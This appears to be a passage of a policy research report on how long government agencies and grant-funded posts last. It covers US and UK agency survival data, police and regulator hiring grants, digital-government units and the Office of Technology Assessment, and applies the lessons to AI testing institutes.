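In a 2004 article, Lewis found that Congress can help an agency last, at least on average, by creating it through statute and so protecting it from the president. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive for 15 years than agencies created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive for 50 years.

Other protections also had large estimated effects. Some agencies can avoid the normal budget review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Their estimated chance of lasting 50 years was close to 60%, compared with 20% for other agencies. The chance was about 35% for agencies whose leaders serve fixed terms and 25% for those whose leaders don't. The type of work mattered too, with regulators having a 48% chance and other agencies 25%. Greasley and Hanretty likewise found that British agencies meant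 to make regulation more credible were less likely to close.

Lewis's comparison combines all forms of executive action, while Carpenter and Lewis separate them. The table shows the results of one of their models, converted into hazards relative to agencies created by executive order. A reorganisation plan was a presidential proposal that took effect unless Congress blocked it.

| How the agency began | Hazard relative to an executive order | 95% range |
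|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 1.00 | Comparison group |
| Departmental order | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| Reorganisation plan | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.80 |
| Statute | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.53 |

An agency with a statute therefore has about half the hazard of one created by a department and about a third of the hazard of one created by executive order. The gap between departmental and executive orders is much less certain, and it is not significant at the 5% level in the study's other models. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also found that a weaker legal origin raised the hazard, but they ranked departmental orders as the weakest. Statutes were the safest origin in both studies, but the order of the others is unsettled.

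Part of the effect arises because a president or department can usually close a body it created without asking Congress, whereas closing a statutory agency normally requires legislation. Lewis adds that protected agencies last because their policies stay closer to what Congress wants, but this is an assumption, since no measure of policy works across so many agencies. Strong early support could also explain some of the difference. Lewis controls for the type of work and for divided government when the agency began, but has no direct measure of support from the people and groups the agency serves.

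The effect of protection can also change as an agency ages. Among the New Deal agencies, Boin and colleagues found that independence from the existing bureaucracy increased the risk of termination for about the first five and a half years and reduced it afterwards. The effect of having a board or commission reversed in the same way at about six and a half years. A new agency may need a larger organisation's help before it can benefit from independence.

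Later governments can also dismantle such protections. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every agency in Sweden's executive administration from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganise to undo their predecessors' attempts to insulate agencies from control.

### What this implies for the AI institutes

The US and UK institutes began by administrative decision rather than statute. The US institute most closely resembles the agencies that began by departmental order. Some American bills would give it a statutory basis, which would cut its risk of closure by about half if the American estimates apply to it. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so it resembles the regulators that tended to last longer in the American and British data.

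The UK and US institutes are about three years old and are entering the period, from three to nine years, when independent US agencies were most likely to close. If the risk of closure peaks at five years, the peak would fall in late 2028 or soon after, but based on the range of estimates in Carpenter and Lewis, it could fall anywhere from 2025 to 2035. Surviving until 2026 is weak evidence of long-term security under any of these estimates.

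The US institute has also faced two of the political conditions that Lewis associates with closure. It began under a Democratic president, and from January 2025 it worked under a Republican president and a Republican Congress. In Lewis's first model, those conditions together roughly triple the risk of closure. Even so, tripling the average yearly risk from 4% to 12% leaves a 77% chance of lasting two years.

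Britain's governing party changed in July 2024, eight months after the UK institute opened, and the new government kept the institute. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a change of party does not raise an agency's risk of being abolished, though one case adds little to a study covering 23 years.

All these comparisons apply the data to institutes unlike most of the agencies studied. Lewis excluded research institutions and offices too small to appear in the Government Manual, and the data include few bodies that resemble an AI testing institute, apart from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Both AI institutes are also units within government organisations. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues left such units out of their study because they close much more easily and often than the agencies they belong to. The American estimates may therefore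 understate the risk that an institute will close, though less may be lost in a closure than they suggest, because the parent organisation could keep the staff.

Under Lewis's rules, the US institute's two name changes would not count as closures. But the institute would count as closed if the government moved it to another department and gave it a new name and different functions, even if every evaluator moved with it.

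An institute can also stay open while losing most of its original team to ordinary turnover. An institute with a constant 4% yearly risk of closure has an 82% chance of being open after five years. If 15% of its staff leave each year, the illustrative rate in the staffing model above, only 44% of the original evaluators would remain.

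## What happened to staff when hiring grants ended

Studies of expired hiring grants can count the posts that remain, so they can detect when a team shrinks inside an agency that stays open, which studies of agency closures miss. A grant's lasting effect on staffing depends on how many posts it funded that the employer would not have funded anyway, and on how many the employer keeps once it has to pay for them itself.

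Grant-makers try to ensure that grants add new posts and that those posts last. A ban on supplanting forbids recipients to spend the money on posts they would have funded anyway. A retention requirement obliges them to keep the funded posts for a time after the grant ends.

### Technical staff at state electricity regulators

The closest precedent for AI oversight comes from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, a stimulus law passed during the recession. It paid for a surge of electricity projects, many of which needed approval from state regulators. Utilities proposed smart grids (which add digital metering and control to the electricity network), energy storage and carbon capture. According to the Department of Energy's *Recovery Act* summary, the regulators received money to hire new staff and retrain existing employees so they could review these projects quickly. The department's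 list of awards adds up to $44,288,920, shared among 48 states and the District of Columbia.

Wisconsin's Public Service Commission asked for $893,428 to employ an engineer, a policy analyst and a financial specialist for three years. Lang (2009), in *Public Service Commission*, set out the request for the state legislature's finance committee. The recruits would hold "project positions", state jobs that could last four years at most. Lang gave legislators two possible end dates for the posts. The first, 14 June 2013, allowed for three years of work plus six months for recruitment and final reports. The second, 14 December 2013, matched the longest period that the federal programme permitted. Legislators could also approve the money without setting an end date, or refuse it, but none of the options made the posts permanent.

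The fixed sum also forced a choice between experienced staff and longer posts. Wisconsin budgeted to pay the analyst and the financial specialist at the top of the pay range. Hiring both at the bottom would have saved $191,400 over three years, including benefits, or most of a year's cost for the whole team. At Wisconsin's cost per post, the national programme could have employed only about 150 people for three years.

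Vermont's Public Service Board planned even shorter jobs. It planned to hire one analyst for three and a half years, and a second analyst and a part-time administrator for two years each, according to grant papers that a fiscal analyst for the state legislature sent to legislators (Lavery, 2009). The board's chairman asked for quick approval because utility analysts took a long time to recruit.

Vermont also planned to spend about a fifth of its $765,835 on courses, visiting experts and travel, mostly for existing staff. Wisconsin set aside just over 1% for travel and training. Vermont's approach could preserve some skills after the new posts closed, because permanent employees would have taken the same courses. The board expected to train 16 people in each of the first two years, 15 in the third and 14 in the fourth, which suggests that it planned to return to its former size.

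An analyst for North Dakota's legislature asked the regulator whether it could use its stimulus money for work the state was already funding. Gallion (2011) replied "Absolutely not" in *Executive Budget Analysis Questions*, because the federal terms ruled out replacing state money. The programme, which was meant to speed up reviews, had been running for more than a year, and Gallion confirmed that $658,217, or 86% of the state's award, was still available for the two-year budget beginning in 2011.

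New Hampshire's $783,538 award was meant to create staff capacity to work on modernising the electricity system "in the long term", according to ProPublica's record of it, *Grant*. The grant could last four years at most, so it could achieve this only if the state took over the salaries or permanent staff learned the skills.

The federal terms did little to keep staff on after the grant ended. Vermont had to write a workforce plan that covered hiring, training and retaining specialists, but the official measures of success were the numbers of people hired, people trained and cases handled. A regulator could do well on all three and still let every recruit go at the end. Vermont also contributed nothing to the cost, so it would have no budget line of its own for these staff when the federal money stopped.

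These state documents date from 2009 to 2011, before the posts were due to close. They show that Wisconsin and Vermont designed the jobs to end, but not whether the staff left. A regulator could still have kept a good analyst's skills by moving the analyst into a permanent vacancy.

### The terms of the police hiring grants

Researchers know much more about what happened to police posts. A 1994 crime law set aside nearly $9 billion for the Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) programme, which aimed to add 100,000 officers across the United States. A hiring grant paid up to 75% of a new officer's salary and benefits for three years, normally capped at $75,000 per officer (Roth and Ryan, 2000, *The COPS Program After 4 Years*).

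The $75,000 limit per officer mattered for better-paid officers. An officer who cost $50,000 a year would cost $150,000 over the three-year grant. 75% of that is $112,500, which exceeds the limit, so the police agency would receive $75,000 and pay the other $75,000 itself, or $25,000 a year. When the grant ended, its annual cost for that officer would double to $50,000. For an officer who cost $30,000 a year, the agency's annual cost would quadruple from $7,500 to $30,000.

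Koper, Moore and Roth (2002) report in *Putting 100,000 Officers on the Street* that agencies with early grants only had to make a "good faith" effort to keep the posts. From April 1998 applicants had to submit a written retention plan. In August 1998 the Justice Department's COPS Office first defined the requirement, which was to keep the posts for at least one full budget cycle, usually a year, after the cycle in which the grant expired.

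The office applied this rule together with the ban on supplanting. If an agency with 100 officers received a grant for five more, it had to keep 105 officers throughout the grant and the retention period. If three of its other officers left, it had to replace them rather than let the force fall to 102 and claim to have kept the five new posts.

By mid-1998, the prospect of having to pay the officers themselves later was the main influence on agencies' decisions not to apply. Of the 10,537 agencies that had received a grant by the end of 1997, 761 had withdrawn by March 1998, and Roth and Ryan attribute about 40% of withdrawals to the cost of keeping the officers. The agencies that remained were probably more willing or able to take over the salaries, so the programme's retention rates are probably higher than they would have been for police agencies in general.

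### What police agencies planned and what they kept

In mid-1998, before the COPS Office had defined the retention period, interviewers asked grant recipients about their plans. About 66% were "certain" they would keep the officers, and another 24% were "almost positive". But 52% were uncertain about their long-term plans.

Many agencies also expected to keep the officers without keeping the increase in staff. About 37% planned to move them into posts vacated by others, and 20% planned to cut posts elsewhere. Since 5% expected to do both, about half of the agencies had a plan that could preserve the recruits' jobs while the force shrank back. Roth and Ryan caution that some respondents may not have understood the rules.

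In a survey in the summer of 2000, interviewers could ask agencies what they had done as well as what they intended to do. They reached 1,270 agencies, more than 85% of those they approached, and asked 638 early grant recipients about officer retention. Of these, 277 had posts old enough to cut without breaking the rules. Both large agencies, which served at least 50,000 people, and small ones had kept about 80% of these posts. The 90% confidence range was 63% to 91% for large agencies and 70% to 86% for small ones.

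Koper and colleagues used a strict definition of a kept post. If an agency still had all five of its funded posts but had cut three others to pay for them, they counted only two as kept. They also counted a post as lost if the person interviewed could not say what had happened to it. However, they relied on reports from police chiefs and their deputies, and chiefs had some reason to describe favourably a programme they might want more money from.

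The survey also covered civilian posts, of which large agencies had kept 80% and small agencies 77%. These posts are slightly closer to technical oversight work because they included crime analysts, but the samples were small and grouped analysts with clerks, dispatchers and property-room managers.

In *Hiring and Retention Issues in Police Agencies*, Koper, Maguire and Moore (2001) used the same survey to count agencies instead of posts. Nearly three-quarters of the agencies with expired grants had kept all the posts without shrinking the rest of the force. Almost every agency had kept either all or none. For a country with only one AI testing body, an average retention rate of 80% may therefore be better understood as a one-in-four or one-in-five chance of losing all the extra posts than as a predictable loss of a fifth.

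The 2001 report also compared the grants with ordinary growth in police forces. Between 1975 and 1994, small agencies that expanded by at least 20% still had at least some of the new posts one to two years later in 72% to 81% of cases, and five years later in 59%. For large agencies that expanded by at least 5%, the figures were 87% to 92% and 79%. The early results for the COPS posts were similar. Police agencies often cut new posts within a few years however the posts were funded, so some of the losses after a grant would probably have happened even if the funding had not expired.

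The survey was done at a favourable time for these posts, when the economy was strong and they had been free of federal conditions for no more than two years. About half of the agencies that had cut posts blamed their finances, while only about a tenth cited political turnover. Of the posts still under federal conditions, large agencies expected to keep 76% for at least five years and small agencies expected to keep 66%, but they made these forecasts before the later downturns.

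Federal money also continued to arrive. Agencies with four or more grants had received 47% of the programme's funds by the end of 1997. Few agencies moved an expired post onto another grant, but a new grant could still free up money in the budget that paid for the old post. The programme has outlived its original purpose. In an early history of its funding, the Congressional Research Service describes appropriations for police hiring as "almost non-existent" from 2005 to 2008, followed by $1 billion in 2009. Its later report, *The Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) Program*, finds that the programme's total funding rose between 2015 and 2024.

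### How many of the posts were additional

A survey of surviving posts cannot show how many officers an agency would have hired without the grant. If a city had already decided to hire ten officers and used federal money to pay them, all ten posts might still exist years later even though the programme had added none.

One way to estimate the difference is to extend past trends. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Executive Summary* of a report critical of the programme calculates that the country had between 6,231 and 39,617 more officers in 1998 than earlier hiring trends predicted. The lowest figure is based on the trend from 1989 to 1993, and the highest on the trend from 1975 to 1993. Koper and colleagues consider the lowest figure less credible because it rests on so few years, and because the fall in crime after 1993 might have slowed hiring anyway. This method also attributes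 the effects of any other changes after 1993 to the grants.

William Evans and Emily Owens used data from 1990 to 2001 to compare 2,074 cities that received different amounts of money, and found about 0.7 extra officers for each funded post. Because they followed each city over time, permanent differences between cities do not distort the result. But a city may win a grant just when its needs or prospects are changing, and those changes could also affect hiring.

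The 2009 stimulus offered a better comparison. The COPS Office scored every application and funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out, with some adjustments to spread it across states and between large and small places. *More COPS, Less Crime* (Mello 2018) compared 791 cities above the cut-off with 3,536 below it. The funded cities were larger and poorer and had more crime, so Mello compared changes in police numbers instead of levels. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2009. If those trends would have stayed similar without the grants, the gap that opened afterwards measures the grants' effect.

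By 2010 the cities that won grants had 0.97 more officers per 10,000 residents than they would have had otherwise. The grants had paid for an average of 1.7 per 10,000, so the programme had added just under 0.6 officers for each funded post. Much of this gain came from saving existing jobs, since police numbers fell sharply during the recession in cities that were turned down and rose slightly in those that won grants.

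Philip Cook and colleagues compared only agencies that scored just above and just below the 2009 cut-off. They found that the grants increased the number of officers by 1.9% in 2009, according to *Assessing the COPS Office*, a bibliography by Scheider, Spence and Hamilton that the office itself published. Agencies with such similar scores should be much alike, so this design depends less on assumptions about trends. But it provides little evidence about agencies with very high or low scores, and Mello found that cities just above the cut-off still had larger populations and higher unemployment than those just below.

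Mello studied the subject again in 2024, using data on 10,410 agencies and all the grants from 2009 to 2016. According to a summary by Scheider and colleagues, each funded post added 0.30 to 0.45 officers in the three years after an award, or closer to 0.60 in more flexible statistical models. On the lower estimates, the government had to fund two to three posts to add one officer.

This result covers roughly the period when the grant was still funding posts, so it measures how many posts were additional at the start, not how many were retained. A low number could reflect supplanting or slow hiring. The 80% in the survey measures how many posts remained after the grant and the retention period. A programme's lasting effect depends on both how many posts it adds and how many remain.

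Suppose a grant funds 100 posts and 80 remain after it ends. Some of the 100 are additional, meaning the agency would not have funded them without the grant. If additional posts survive as often as the rest, 80% of them last. But an agency would probably find it easiest to keep the posts it had meant to fund anyway. If it kept all of those, all 20 lost posts would be additional ones.

| Additional posts per 100 funded, during the grant | Additional posts left if all types survive equally | Additional posts left if the agency keeps every post it would have funded anyway |
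|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 10 |
| 45 | 36 | 25 |
| 60 | 48 | 40 |

A programme with an 80% retention rate might leave 10 to 48 additional posts for every 100 it funded. The calculation combines a survey from 2000 with estimates for grants made after 2009, and it does not establish which row or column is right. It shows why a ban on supplanting matters as much as a duty to keep the posts.

### After the 2009 grants ran out

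In a 2018 paper, Mello followed cities long enough to see what happened as the grants expired. The 2009 grants were more generous than earlier ones and covered a new officer's full entry-level salary and benefits for three years, after which the city had to pay for all of it.

The table gives Mello's estimates for October of each year, adjusted for grants that cities won in later rounds. The ranges are based on the published standard errors.

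| Year | Extra officers per 10,000 residents | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.77 |
| 2010 | 0.97 | 0.57 to 1.37 |
| 2011 | 0.85 | 0.36 to 1.34 |
| 2012 | 0.74 | 0.17 to 1.31 |
| 2013 | 0.86 | 0.22 to 1.51 |
| 2014 | 0.43 | −0.21 to 1.07 |

Cities received the money in the summer of 2009, so the earliest grants ran out in the summer of 2012. Grants ended later in cities that took time to hire. The effect was still large in 2013 but half as large in 2014. This is roughly what we would expect if cities kept the officers for about a year after the grant ended and then began to give up the posts.

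The evidence for such a drop is weak, however. The range for 2014 includes both a complete loss of the extra officers and no loss since 2010. The gap could also have narrowed because the cities that were refused grants recovered from the recession and started hiring again. In that case, the cities that won grants might have kept every funded officer, and the grants would have saved some jobs for five years without permanently enlarging the police.

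### How far police posts resemble AI evaluators

The two programmes differed in almost everything that affects whether a post lasts.

| | Electricity regulators | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Engineers, policy analysts and financial analysts | Mostly police officers |
| Recipient's share of the cost | Nothing in Vermont | At least 25% in the 1990s; nothing for entry-level pay and benefits in 2009 |
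| Local source of money afterwards | The state regulator's budget | The budget of the city, county or other police authority |
| Ban on supplanting | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to keep posts | None among the tasks and measures in Vermont's award | One full budget cycle after the grant, as defined in 1998 |
| Evidence on what happened | Plans from 2009 to 2011 | Surveys and staffing data from hundreds or thousands of agencies |

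AI evaluators' work is more like that of the electricity analysts, but nearly all the evidence on outcomes comes from the police. The biggest difference between police officers and AI evaluators is how easily an employer can replace someone who leaves. In 2000, screening and training a new officer took an average of 31 weeks in a small agency and 43 weeks in a large one, and about nine in ten recruits completed the training. Many agencies struggled to find good applicants, but an agency that kept a post in its budget could usually expect to fill it with a qualified officer within a year.

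Police skills also tend to stay in public service. Koper and colleagues estimate that 45% of officers who left small agencies, and 24% of those who left large ones, went on to other law enforcement work. An evaluator who leaves a government institute can join an AI company for much higher pay. Keeping a post therefore does much more to preserve the skill in policing than in AI evaluation.

For the same reason, a retention requirement would be harder to write for AI oversight. The police rule protected posts regardless of who held them, which worked tolerably well because one trained officer can do much the same job as another. A ministry could satisfy an identical rule by replacing 26 evaluators with 26 policy officers, as the hypothetical Model Testing Office did with some of its vacancies. A useful rule would have to specify technical jobs and enough pay to fill them, and might also require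 the body to keep running its own tests.

Someone would also have to enforce a retention requirement. The COPS Office could monitor a city because the federal government was paying and the city was a separate government. A national AI institute usually gets both its temporary and its permanent money from the same government, as the US institute does through the technology loan and the appropriation. A finance ministry is unlikely to penalise itself for cutting posts. Retention requirements fit better where a foundation or another government pays for the hiring, for example if Congress funded AI specialists at state regulators.

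Requiring grant recipients to contribute to salaries from the start could help in either case. By mid-1998, about 95% of the police agencies surveyed said that the funded officers were already in their base budget or would be by the time the grant expired. A ministry that paid a quarter of its evaluators' salaries in the first year and half in the second would face a smaller increase in spending when the grant ended, and the posts would already be in its base budget. The police experience also suggests that some agencies would decline the money under this requirement.

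COPS also paid for equipment, such as computers in patrol cars, on the theory that officers who spent less time on paperwork could spend more on the street. On average, agencies expected to gain 92% to 93% of the officer time the programme had planned for. Koper and colleagues point out that these gains fade as the equipment becomes obsolete, whereas posts can disappear soon after a grant expires. AI evaluation software might also outlast its funding, but many of the tests it runs would become obsolete far sooner than a patrol-car computer.

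AI bodies have one advantage over local police agencies because the salaries of a few dozen evaluators are a tiny part of a national budget, while five extra officers can be a serious expense for a small town. The most common reason police agencies gave for cutting posts was that they could not afford them. A national government would find it harder to defend cutting evaluators for that reason.

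## Case histories of digital-government units and a congressional technology office

Digital-government units resemble an AI testing institute more closely than a police force does. They recruit engineers and designers who could earn more elsewhere, often on short appointments, and send them to help departments that may ignore their advice. Clarke (2019), in *Digital government units*, dates the spread of these units from 2011 and finds that they sit at the centre of government and share a method of building something, testing it with users, and using the data to decide what to change. In an earlier working paper, Clarke says that the units differ in governance, resources and powers. The fate of one unit therefore may not predict the fate of the others.

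### Britain's Government Digital Service

Many of the other units copied Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS opened in the Cabinet Office in 2011, after the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox urged ministers to put one team in charge of the government's online services. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, sponsored it and gave it a say over departments' technology spending. At its height it employed several hundred civil servants, fixed-term recruits and contractors.

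Maude, the sponsor of GDS, left the Cabinet Office in May 2015, and Mike Bracken, the unit's first head, left that September. Two months later the Treasury increased the unit's funding, giving it £450 million over four years, but the money did not restore its earlier influence. In 2017 Britain's National Audit Office found that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as reform progressed.

Kattel and Takala, in *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector*, explain this partly by the unit's success. They interviewed current and former employees and concluded that GDS did well by introducing new ways of working, but eventually undermined its own position by helping to turn those skills into recognised professions across government. Departments with their own designers and product managers need a central team less. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from insiders, who may prefer it to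 the alternatives. Officials in the departments that GDS tried to control might have put more weight on the quarrels.

In 2021 the government moved strategy and standards to a new Central Digital and Data Office and left GDS with shared products such as GOV.UK, the main government website. It reunited the two in January 2025. The enlarged GDS, now in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also took in the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services. GDS kept its name for 14 years, but in that time it lost its sponsor, its first leaders and some of its main functions, before regaining the functions. A study that tracked only the name would miss these changes.

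### The US Digital Service

The Obama administration set up the US Digital Service (USDS) in August 2014, after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. USDS was part of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Its specialists served two-year terms and could stay for four years at most.

The unit had roughly 100 employees in November 2015, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016), and about 200 by September 2021, according to Axios' *New boss for government's tech "SWAT team"* (2021). It kept growing under presidents of both parties. Matt Cutts, a former Google engineer, ran it from 2017 until April 2021, including all of Donald Trump's first term.

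In March 2021 Congress gave USDS $200 million in pandemic-relief money, one of several one-off sums for federal technology listed in Nextgov's *COVID Relief Bill Boosts CISA, GSA and Digital Service Funding* (2021). Another $150 million went to a fund for digital services at the General Services Administration (GSA), according to GSA's *How the American Rescue Plan helped digital services move* (2024). USDS had until the end of September 2024 to commit its $200 million. Spread evenly over those three and a half years, that comes to about $57 million a year, or nearly $250,000 per person for a staff of 230, so the relief money alone could have paid for most or all of the unit.

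In *Time to turn the government's tech startup into a grown up*, Cornelius argued that the windfall had made USDS "less accountable and more dysfunctional" and that Congress should take the money back. Cornelius had worked for the Senate committee that oversees government operations, and the article is an opinion piece rather than an audit. But the concern is reasonable, because a unit with more than three years' funding in hand has less reason to justify itself each year to the appropriations committees, whose support it will need when the fund runs out.

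USDS was at its largest, with 230 people, when it published its *Impact Report 2024*. By then it had worked with 31 agencies and recruited more than 700 digital specialists into federal service. More than 50 former members had taken new federal jobs. If all 700 recruits had worked at USDS itself, about 470 would have left by 2024, and roughly one in nine of those would have taken another federal job. Some of the 700 may have gone straight to other agencies, in which case fewer people left USDS and a larger share of them stayed in government. Either way, many former USDS specialists probably left federal service.

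USDS also tried to leave skills behind by having its teams work beside an agency's staff and contractors, help the agency hire, and return to the centre once the agency could manage on its own. It credits this method with in-house digital teams at the Department of Veterans Affairs and at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, where current and former USDS staff started the team in 2014. It also persuaded the Social Security Administration to set up a permanent team for its website. These are the unit's own claims, and they describe the position a year before the political change that ended USDS in its original form.

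On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, an executive order turned USDS into the United States DOGE Service, a base for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. The new leadership dismissed about 40 staff in February, and 21 others resigned together later that month. The office survived with the same initials and legal position in the White House, but its purpose changed and much of the previous team left within six weeks.

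### 18F, which had to pay its own way

GSA, which handles property and purchasing for much of the US government, announced 18F in March 2014 and named it after the agency's address at 18th and F Streets in Washington. Dan Tangherlini, the head of GSA, was its founding sponsor. The unit began with a group of Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists on placements of six to twelve months. Later recruits typically had two-year appointments that GSA could extend to four years.

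Tangherlini paid for 18F from the Acquisition Services Fund, a revolving fund financed by the fees other agencies pay to GSA. The fund held $1.29 billion in February 2016. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) describes the arrangement as a reliable source of money that would sustain the programme "through administrations". In return, 18F had to charge its clients enough to recover all its costs. The table shows how far short it fell, in millions of dollars.

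| Financial year | Spending | Revenue | Loss | Revenue 18F had forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.65 | 0 | 8.65 | 4.76 |
| 2015 | 31.76 | 22.26 | 9.50 | 32.58 |
| 2016, first nine months | 41.33 | 27.82 | 13.52 | 84.18 for the full year |

The inspectors blamed managers' overestimates of revenue, their continued hiring, and the time staff spent on work that 18F could not bill. In the first nine months of 2016, the unit recovered 67 cents of every dollar it spent. To break even through prices alone, with clients buying the same number of hours, it would have had to charge about 49% more, raising its top hourly rate from $205 to about $305. It had kept prices low to avoid discouraging demand. Even then, GSA, its parent agency, accounted for about a third of the value of all its agreements.

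An AI testing team that sold its services to other agencies would probably have the same trouble, perhaps more. New tests and better methods benefit every later client, but no single client has much reason to pay for developing them. A team under pressure to recover its costs would be tempted to skip that work and repeat its existing tests.

By June 2016, 18F's finances had drawn Congress's attention. Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016) reports that 18F's managers expected to cover their costs by 2019, and that legislators wanted to know why the government needed both 18F and USDS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, surveyed the agencies that 18F had helped, and 23 of the 26 that replied were pleased, according to 18F's *GAO report shows satisfied customers, areas for improvement* (2016).

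The unit survived for almost nine years after those early losses. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) describes a run of critical audits, including a 2023 finding that agencies had received false assurances about the security of Login.gov, a shared sign-in service. The article also reports that 18F had regained some of its clients' trust over the last four years or so. By its tenth anniversary, the unit had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and had also worked for the White House and Congress.

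GSA closed 18F overnight on 28 February 2025 and dismissed all of its roughly 85 employees. Thomas Shedd, the official who announced the closure, told staff that the administration had identified 18F as "non-critical" while cutting consulting work. He did not cite the unit's finances, though GSA's leaders had told managers that month to halve their spending. Musk had posted weeks earlier that the unit had been "deleted". Heckman (2025), in *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE*, reported that 80 former employees appealed in May, arguing that the government had unlawfully singled them out and ignored the rules for redundancies.

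Cloud.gov, an 18F product that hosts websites and software for federal agencies, was already a separate service when GSA closed the team, according to Data Center Dynamics' *DOGE shuts down General Services Administration technology consulting unit*. 18F had also published its code and guides for other agencies to reuse, which Lawfare counts among the team's founding principles. GSA first told FedScoop that the closure affected no other programme in the same division, but Shedd soon warned that he would cut the division's workforce by half, according to Biometric Update's *Chaos and consequences in Trump's government-wide digital overhaul*.

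### Two units that began on fixed budgets

Canada and Australia provide a better test of what happens when start-up money ends. Canada's 2017 budget funded the Canadian Digital Service for three years. Its sponsor was Scott Brison, the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending and administration. Its first chief executive, Aaron Snow, had been executive director of the US government's 18F. Brison left politics in 2019, before the initial funding ran out, but the government still renewed it. In 2023 the government moved the unit from the Treasury Board's secretariat to the department that runs benefits and employment services.

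Australia's Digital Transformation Office opened in 2015 on a four-year budget, with Malcolm Turnbull, then the communications minister, as its sponsor. Turnbull became prime minister that September, but in October 2016, with most of the office's original budget still to come, his government replaced it with a Digital Transformation Agency that had a broader role overseeing technology projects. Paul Shetler, who had led the original office, resigned within weeks because he disagreed with the new direction.

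Both governments kept their units open after the start-up period ended, so a unit can continue past a set end date. But a renewed budget does not show that the original specialists stayed. The Australian office also changed course while its funding was secure and its sponsor was prime minister.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had the legal protection that the digital units lacked. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise on the likely effects of new technologies. Legislators had complained that the president's agencies had far more experts than Congress did, and that Congress had to take too much on trust. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the design. OTA's policy was set by a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its director served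 for up to six years. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it worked by analysis and by consulting outsiders.

Congress funded the Office of Technology Assessment through annual appropriations, which rose from $2 million in 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in 1995. Adjusted for inflation, funding peaked in 1992. Congress capped the office's staff at 143 from 1985, and contractors supplied much of the additional specialist knowledge. The office produced about 750 reports, papers and other documents in just over two decades.

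Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and removed the office's funding the following year, as part of a wider effort to shrink the government. Their main argument, made by Ron Packard, the representative in charge of the spending bill, was that other congressional agencies could do the same work. Packard conceded that OTA had "done a good job" and employed good professionals. Older complaints also counted against the office. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after the decision they were meant to inform. Some Republicans had distrusted it since the 1980s, when it doubted that President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would work.

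Congress came close to keeping the office's staff. Representative Amo Houghton proposed to cut 50 of its 190 jobs, reduce its budget from $22 million to $15 million and move the rest of the office into the Congressional Research Service. The House passed a bill that included a transfer, but Senate appropriators objected that the two organisations worked so differently that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the final law left the transfer out. The office closed on 29 September 1995, with $3.6 million to pay for winding it up.

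Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office still has a legal structure, duties and powers, but it has had no money, staff or governing board for three decades. Statutory agencies last longer on average, but OTA's statute did not guarantee funding, so opponents could close the office by leaving one line out of a spending bill. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final law again provided nothing.

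### Rebuilding the function inside a larger agency

GAO, one of the agencies that was supposed to take over the work, did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002. Congress had set aside up to $500,000 for a pilot, and GAO consulted 35 outside experts on using fingerprints and similar identifiers at borders. For years afterwards, GAO received little or no money for this work. Legislators rejected a proposal for a $30 million centre in GAO's 2005 budget, then provided $2.5 million for assessments in 2008.

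Between 2002 and April 2020, GAO published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA produced 750 documents, more than 30 a year, but that total includes background papers and workshop proceedings, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The slow recovery fits the staffing model described earlier.

In 2019, 24 years after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a dedicated science and technology office at Congress's request. The office had 49 staff and planned to grow to 100 to 140, depending on demand. Its output has since risen sharply. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), by GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, including some still under way. Eight of them have "artificial intelligence" in the title.

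The rebuilt function has the opposite legal position from OTA's. As of 2020, Congress had funded GAO's technology assessments and given instructions about them in committee reports, but had passed no law specifically authorising them. GAO's size and long history make up for some of that, but being part of GAO also exposes the specialists to disputes unrelated to their work. GAO has accused the Trump administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had voted, and in 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's own budget by 48%, to $415 million, according to MeriTalk's *House panel votes to slash GAO budget, Democrats cry foul*. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* warned that technology assessment could disappear under that plan. The group wants Congress to revive OTA, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

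The cut did not become law, and GAO received $811.9 million for 2026, the same as the year before. But a flat budget still shrinks an agency when its costs rise. Brown told senators in April 2026 that even a 5.9% increase for 2027 would leave GAO with 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 financial year. Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that the House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill in May to cut the budget by 25%, while a Senate draft in November offered the full increase. Meanwhile, a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026.

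### Money, sponsors, conflict or success

There are four competing explanations for what happened to these units: their money ran out, they lost their sponsor, they clashed with the departments around them, or they spread their skills so well that a central team seemed unnecessary.

| Unit | Money | Sponsor | Conflict | Spread of skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS | Budget rose in late 2015 | Left in 2015 | Control over departments' technology | Wide, into departments' own teams |
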